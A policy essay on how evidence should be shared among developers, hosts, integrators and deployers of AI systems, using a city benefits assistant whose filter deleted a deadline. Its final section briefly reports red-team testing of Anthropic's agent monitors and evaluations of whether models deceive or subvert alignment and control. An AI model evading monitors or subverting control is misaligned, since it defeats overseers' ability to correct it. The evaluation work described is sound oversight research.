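Laws and contracts give the city some of its suppliers' evidence, but the owner of the rented filter may still refuse to explain why it deleted the ten-day deadline. One argument that it shouldn't be free to refuse starts from control:

1. Whoever has to answer for a system's behaviour needs evidence of what produced it.
2. Much of that evidence exists only with the company that operates the component.
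3. Nobody else can recreate it at reasonable cost.
4. Bargaining between companies won't reliably supply it.

The company that operates a component should have to share the evidence about it, whether or not the company is at fault. For example, a company that operates a filter would have to show what the filter removed, even if it worked exactly as the vendor had set it up. Nobody would then need to settle who was to blame before asking for the records.

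### How well the argument holds up

An agency can sometimes remedy a failure without knowing its cause, by refunding the resident or having the vendor add the deadline to every reply. But adding the deadline fixes only the omission already found. If the filter removes every sentence containing "you may lose", residents will also miss the deadlines for reporting a new lodger or a change of address, and the agency will discover these omissions one complaint at a time. The agency may also have to give reasons at an appeal. It therefore needs evidence less for compensating residents than for explaining a failure or preventing the next one.

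When text passes from one company to another, both can keep a copy, so the vendor can find the deleted sentence. But it can't find out on its own which rule matched, how high the threshold was, or whether the filter's owner had changed either of them that week. A duty to share is most useful for facts like these, which never leave the component. Sometimes even the component's operator lacks them because its software didn't record them, so the duty has to include keeping records.

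One objection to the claim that nobody else can recreate the evidence is that the agency can test the whole assistant. Suppose it asks 50 questions about new jobs every night and raises an alarm if four or more replies leave out the deadline. If the assistant normally omits the deadline 2% of the time and the replies are independent, the agency will get a false alarm on about 1.8% of nights, or once in eight weeks. If a supplier's change raises the omission rate to 10%, the agency has a 75% chance of noticing on the first night.

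But the alarm doesn't show which supplier was responsible. The host could tell the vendor in one line that it had switched models at two in the morning. Tests also can't recover what happened to a particular resident six weeks ago. They substitute well for a supplier's accuracy figures but poorly for its records of changes and past runs.

Companies share some evidence voluntarily. Anthropic published its account of the three Claude Code faults, Railway explained how PocketOS lost its data, and the developer of the Kimi models checks other companies' copies. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a general economic reason to expect this. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones will. Buyers then assume that sellers who haven't disclosed are worse than average, so the better of those disclose too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing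 to gain by disclosing.

This works only if buyers can understand the evidence and know that the seller has it. The agency may not know that the host exists, so it can't draw conclusions from the host's silence. The voluntary accounts from Anthropic and Railway also followed public complaints, and Google judged that its model's intrusions in May didn't require disclosure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) accepts that customers could in theory obtain suppliers' knowledge by contract, but expects confidentiality to limit what suppliers hand over in practice. It adds that a customer has to know what to ask for.

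Regulators can strengthen customers' bargaining position without placing any duty on suppliers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource a function to make sure the provider discloses developments that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this led providers to offer special terms for financial customers. A similar rule for benefits offices might work less well, because banks are more valuable customers. Reed and colleagues also expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making such promises, because they can't predict what their agents will do.

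The argument therefore supports a narrower duty than its conclusion suggests. Operators should record and share facts about changes and past runs that a customer can't get by testing. The extent of this duty also depends on how much sharing would burden them, which none of the four premises covers.

### Who should carry the main burden

BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* presents the software industry's view that a company's responsibilities should fit its role. Developers know how they built a model but generally not how others use it. Integrators know what they changed but usually have no direct view of the model's development or its later use. Deployers know the particular use and often deal with consumers, but they don't know how the model was trained. BSA argues that duties based on these roles would be workable, because each company could carry them out, and would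 protect people better, because the company best placed to deal with a risk would be required to do so. As a precedent, BSA cites privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on their instructions.

Assessing a system's risks takes knowledge of both its training and its use, so the companies involved have to exchange what they know, though it makes sense not to demand the impossible from any of them. BSA lists what each role can see, but it doesn't set out what one company must give another, and it has no separate role for the host. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, starts from similar observations but also recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers report back on how they refined the system and what effects it had.

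Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm, here the deployer, primarily responsible because it governs the service in which the AI acts, even though it can't control everything the AI does. Suppliers would also be responsible, according to how much each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, but this wouldn't reduce the deployer's responsibility. The agency would still owe the resident an answer, and a regulator could also question the filter's owner.

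The UK already supervises some suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then submit annual self-assessments and take part in scenario tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the few major model developers to become candidates for designation. The regime is meant to prevent system-wide disruption, so it probably wouldn't catch a filter that deletes one kind of sentence. Reed and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what they receive, and that a developer with customers in many countries could face contradictory rules. Microsoft funded their research, though they take responsibility for the views in it.

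Supporters of *strict liability* want a company to pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Justice Roger Traynor gave the classic reasons in a separate opinion in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle. A manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards that its customers can't. It can also insure itself and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product, while the same cost might ruin one injured person. An injured person usually can't identify the cause of a defect, because she doesn't know how the product is made.

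An expert group advising the European Commission applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019. Where several companies operate a technology, the group wanted the one with more control over the risk to be strictly liable. That might be the "backend operator", which continuously defines the technology's features, as the city's vendor does. The group reserved strict liability for technology that operates in public spaces and typically causes significant harm, so it probably wouldn't have included a benefits assistant. It also recommended requiring companies to build logging into their products. If a company failed to record the relevant information or to give a victim reasonable access to it, courts would presume the fact that the missing record should have shown.

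Strict liability would let an injured person win without proving that anyone had been careless. It would also make records less risky for a company to keep, since evidence of carelessness would no longer decide whether it had to pay. But the injured person could be compensated without anyone finding out what caused the harm. A small vendor might also have to pay for a fault in the developer's model if its contract gave it no way to recover the money.

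All three positions depend on much the same records. Companies with role-based duties need them to carry out those duties, regulators need them to divide responsibility, and a company that has paid under strict liability needs them to recover its costs from a supplier. Governments can therefore write rules about records before they decide who pays.

### A list for each party

The table below shows how such duties might apply to the city's assistant. An asterisk marks rules in the EU AI Act that cover only high-risk systems, most of them from December 2027. The last column lists proposals, though some contracts already include a few of them.

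| Party | When | To whom | Already in EU law | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before use | Integrator | The model's uses, limits and type of training data | Known failures; the conditions of its tests |
| Developer | On every change | Host and integrator | Updated documentation for integrators | Notice of new and retired versions, with time to test both |
| Developer | For each run | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also hosts the model |
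| Developer | After an incident | AI Office; integrator | Reports to the AI Office, for the most capable models | Whether other customers have reported the same fault |
| Host | Before use | Integrator | What their written agreement specifies* | Number precision, default settings, how long it keeps logs |
| Host | On every change | Integrator | As agreed* | Time of any change to version, precision or defaults |
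| Host | For each run | Integrator | As agreed* | Version, settings, time and trace identifier |
| Host | After an incident | Integrator | As agreed* | Preserved logs; access to the old version if it still exists |
| Integrator | Before use | Deployer | Instructions for use* | Names of suppliers; what each part assumes about the others |
| Integrator | On every change | Deployer | Notice when it corrects a system that breaks the Act* | Changes to prompts, filters, search or suppliers |
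| Integrator | For each run | Deployer | Must keep logs for six months* | Prompt, retrieved text, draft and filter edits, on request |
| Integrator | After an incident | National authority; deployer | Reports of serious incidents to the authority* | Drafts; reruns with one part changed |
| Deployer | Before use | Integrator | Nothing | Intended use; facts that replies must never omit |
| Deployer | On every change | Integrator | Nothing | Changes to documents, settings or use |
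| Deployer | For each run | Integrator | Must keep the logs it controls for six months* | Cases in which staff overrode the system, with reasons |
| Deployer | After an incident | Integrator, authority and the person affected | Notice of serious incidents; explanations of decisions* | What happened to the people affected, without names |

The host's record for a run can be about 200 bytes, which comes to 200 megabytes for a million runs. The records would contain almost nothing personal, so the host could keep them for years after deleting the text of the conversations.

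The deployer also has a duty to share information. The vendor can't check for the ten-day deadline until the agency explains that the deadline matters. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended that regulators mandate ways for critical information to move in both directions, so that a customer that spots a problem can reach the supplier best placed to fix it. Under the proposals above, the vendor would also tell the agency which model version the host had used. The agency wouldn't need a contract with the host, but it would depend on the vendor to pass the information on.

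### Trade secrets and confidential files

A supplier may fear that its customer will copy what it discloses. The vendor that rents a filter might later build its own, and the filter's rules are what its owner sells. A single deleted sentence, with the name of the rule that removed it, reveals little about how the filter works, but ten thousand such examples might be enough to build an imitation.

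*Tiered disclosure* deals with this by giving different people different amounts:

- Every customer learns which version ran, and when it changed.
- Someone investigating a complaint also sees the deleted sentence and the rule that matched.
- Only a regulator or an independent auditor sees the full set of rules.

But in the city's case, someone may have to compare two companies' secrets. The fault lies in how the vendor's prompt and the filter owner's rules work together, and neither company will show the other its part.

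Medical devices present the same problem. Suppose a company makes a coating for catheters and doesn't want catheter makers to learn the recipe. It can send the recipe to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a *device master file*. When a catheter maker applies for approval, the coating company writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file for that application. The FDA reads the recipe alongside the catheter's design. If it finds a problem with the coating, it gives the details to the coating company and tells the catheter maker only that the file has deficiencies.

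The FDA reviews a master file when an application relies on it, rather than approving the file by itself, because a coating that is safe in one device may be unsafe in another. This approach suits AI components because their safety also depends on what surrounds them. A developer could submit its records of known failures to a regulator, and the vendor could cite them without seeing them.

Such a scheme would need a regulator that examines the vendor's system, but the EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. It would also need reviewers who understand both files, and frequent updates, because a hosted model can change much more often than the recipe for a coating. The vendor would still not learn what was in the developer's file, so if the regulator wrongly approved the combination, the vendor would have had no chance to spot the mistake.

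### Security

Some records would help attackers. Someone who knows which phrases a filter looks for can avoid them, and a log may contain passwords or access tokens. These risks are a good reason to restrict who sees the filter's rules, but a weak reason to withhold the date of a model change or a sentence that the filter removed from a reply about rent. Suppliers can remove credentials from logs before sharing them, and delay publishing details of a flaw until they have fixed it.

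For the most sensitive systems, an outside expert can inspect the evidence without taking it away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators who work in a developer's offices can examine sensitive systems under stronger physical security than remote evaluators can. It proposes adding supervision, vetting, limits on what evaluators take offsite, and contractual cooling-off periods. It concedes that evaluators on site may come across secrets unrelated to the assessment.

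### One audit for many customers

If 200 customers each sent a supplier a yearly questionnaire that took ten hours to answer, the supplier would spend 2,000 hours a year on them. Cloud companies reduce this work by showing all their customers the same *SOC 2* report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. An independent accountant prepares the report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, after examining the company's safeguards for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

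SOC 2 reports handle subcontractors in two ways. Under the *inclusive* method, the accountant also tests the subcontractor's relevant safeguards, which requires the subcontractor's cooperation. Under the more common *carve-out* method, the report describes the subcontractor's work and lists the safeguards the company expects it to have, but the accountant doesn't test them. If the city's vendor carved out the host and the filter's owner, the agency would have to obtain their reports too. The report also lists what customers must do themselves, much like the assumptions in a safety contract.

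Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, hope that such assurance can build up along the supply chain. Each layer would be accountable for its own contribution and would pass assurance to the next through documents, certificates and contracts. This is a sensible way to pass on findings about the parts, but four clean reports cannot establish that the whole assistant works, just as four separate tests cannot.

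Audits can also miss what they are meant to find. Brown describes a 2021 police investigation in Brazil that found illegally mined gold may have ended up in phones, tablets and games consoles, even though the industry had supplier codes of conduct and audits. SOC 2 audits have a further weakness because the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor.

A full audit may cost more than a small filter company can afford. Regulators could instead let such a company keep a few specified records and provide a short signed statement, with an outside check only after a serious complaint. Small firms would also gain from duties on larger ones. Brown warns that a small business selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. If the developer and the host had to notify everyone of changes, the city's vendor wouldn't have to bargain for that notice.

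### Evidence against oneself

Sharing records can expose a company to lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. In the United States a company has no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so it can't withhold its records on that ground, but it can decide not to look for problems. Reed and colleagues explain that monitoring feels risky because the firm's own records then prove that it knew about a fault, whereas a regulator would otherwise have to argue that it should have known. In their example, a bank's required monitoring finds bias, and that one finding could reveal breaches of financial rules, data-protection law and the AI Act.

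Aviation handles this problem with *protected reporting*. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator can't use the reports to penalise the people who sent them, except for accidents and crimes. When it learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty if the person reported the event within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

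Under a 2005 American law, the analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations are confidential, and courts generally can't order their disclosure. The law doesn't give this protection to the patient's original medical record. The same division would be useful for AI suppliers. The filter's owner could tell a neutral body that the filter deletes warnings about lost benefits and share its analysis of why, so that other benefits offices could learn from the report. The resident's lawyer couldn't use the report but could still demand the log of what the filter removed. If the law protected the log as well, suppliers could hide evidence by reporting it.

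Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers might be able to identify the source of a detailed report even without a name. Protecting developers from penalties would also do little to shield them from bad publicity, which may worry them more than a fine.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

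In late 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators see material that they won't publish. Charnock and colleagues trace the idea to two earlier trials. In March, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

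Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

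METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

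A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. That is still better than relying on the company alone, because METR saw the evidence and could disclose how much was missing.

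OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. The team will look at training, evaluations and models in use inside the company.

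The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower. Transluce staff will have six weeks, from early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models and read the models' raw reasoning and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment for the work and states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

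OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

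These programmes are a promising way to check a developer's claims about its own conduct, but their published scope doesn't include customers' products. OpenAI's programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how developers monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally, and leaving other subjects for later. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on the risk that models covertly work against their developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closest to customers, because the consultancy Accenture will draw on its experience of helping businesses and governments use AI in its tests. But Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, not the systems that customers build with them.

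An assessor might still discover something useful to the city, such as that a released model tends to drop conditions from long passages. But none of the announced projects covers that, and a benefits office has no procedure for requesting it. Developers could let customers submit precise questions, such as whether the model behind a certain name changed between two dates. The assessor could check the internal records and answer yes or no, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal how it had changed the model.

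If a separate company hosts the model, the assessor would have to ask that company instead. In the resident's case, the filter's owner has the answer, but that firm would struggle to accommodate a team of six. It would be more realistic to require the firm to keep a log of deleted sentences and have an outside auditor occasionally check that the log is complete.
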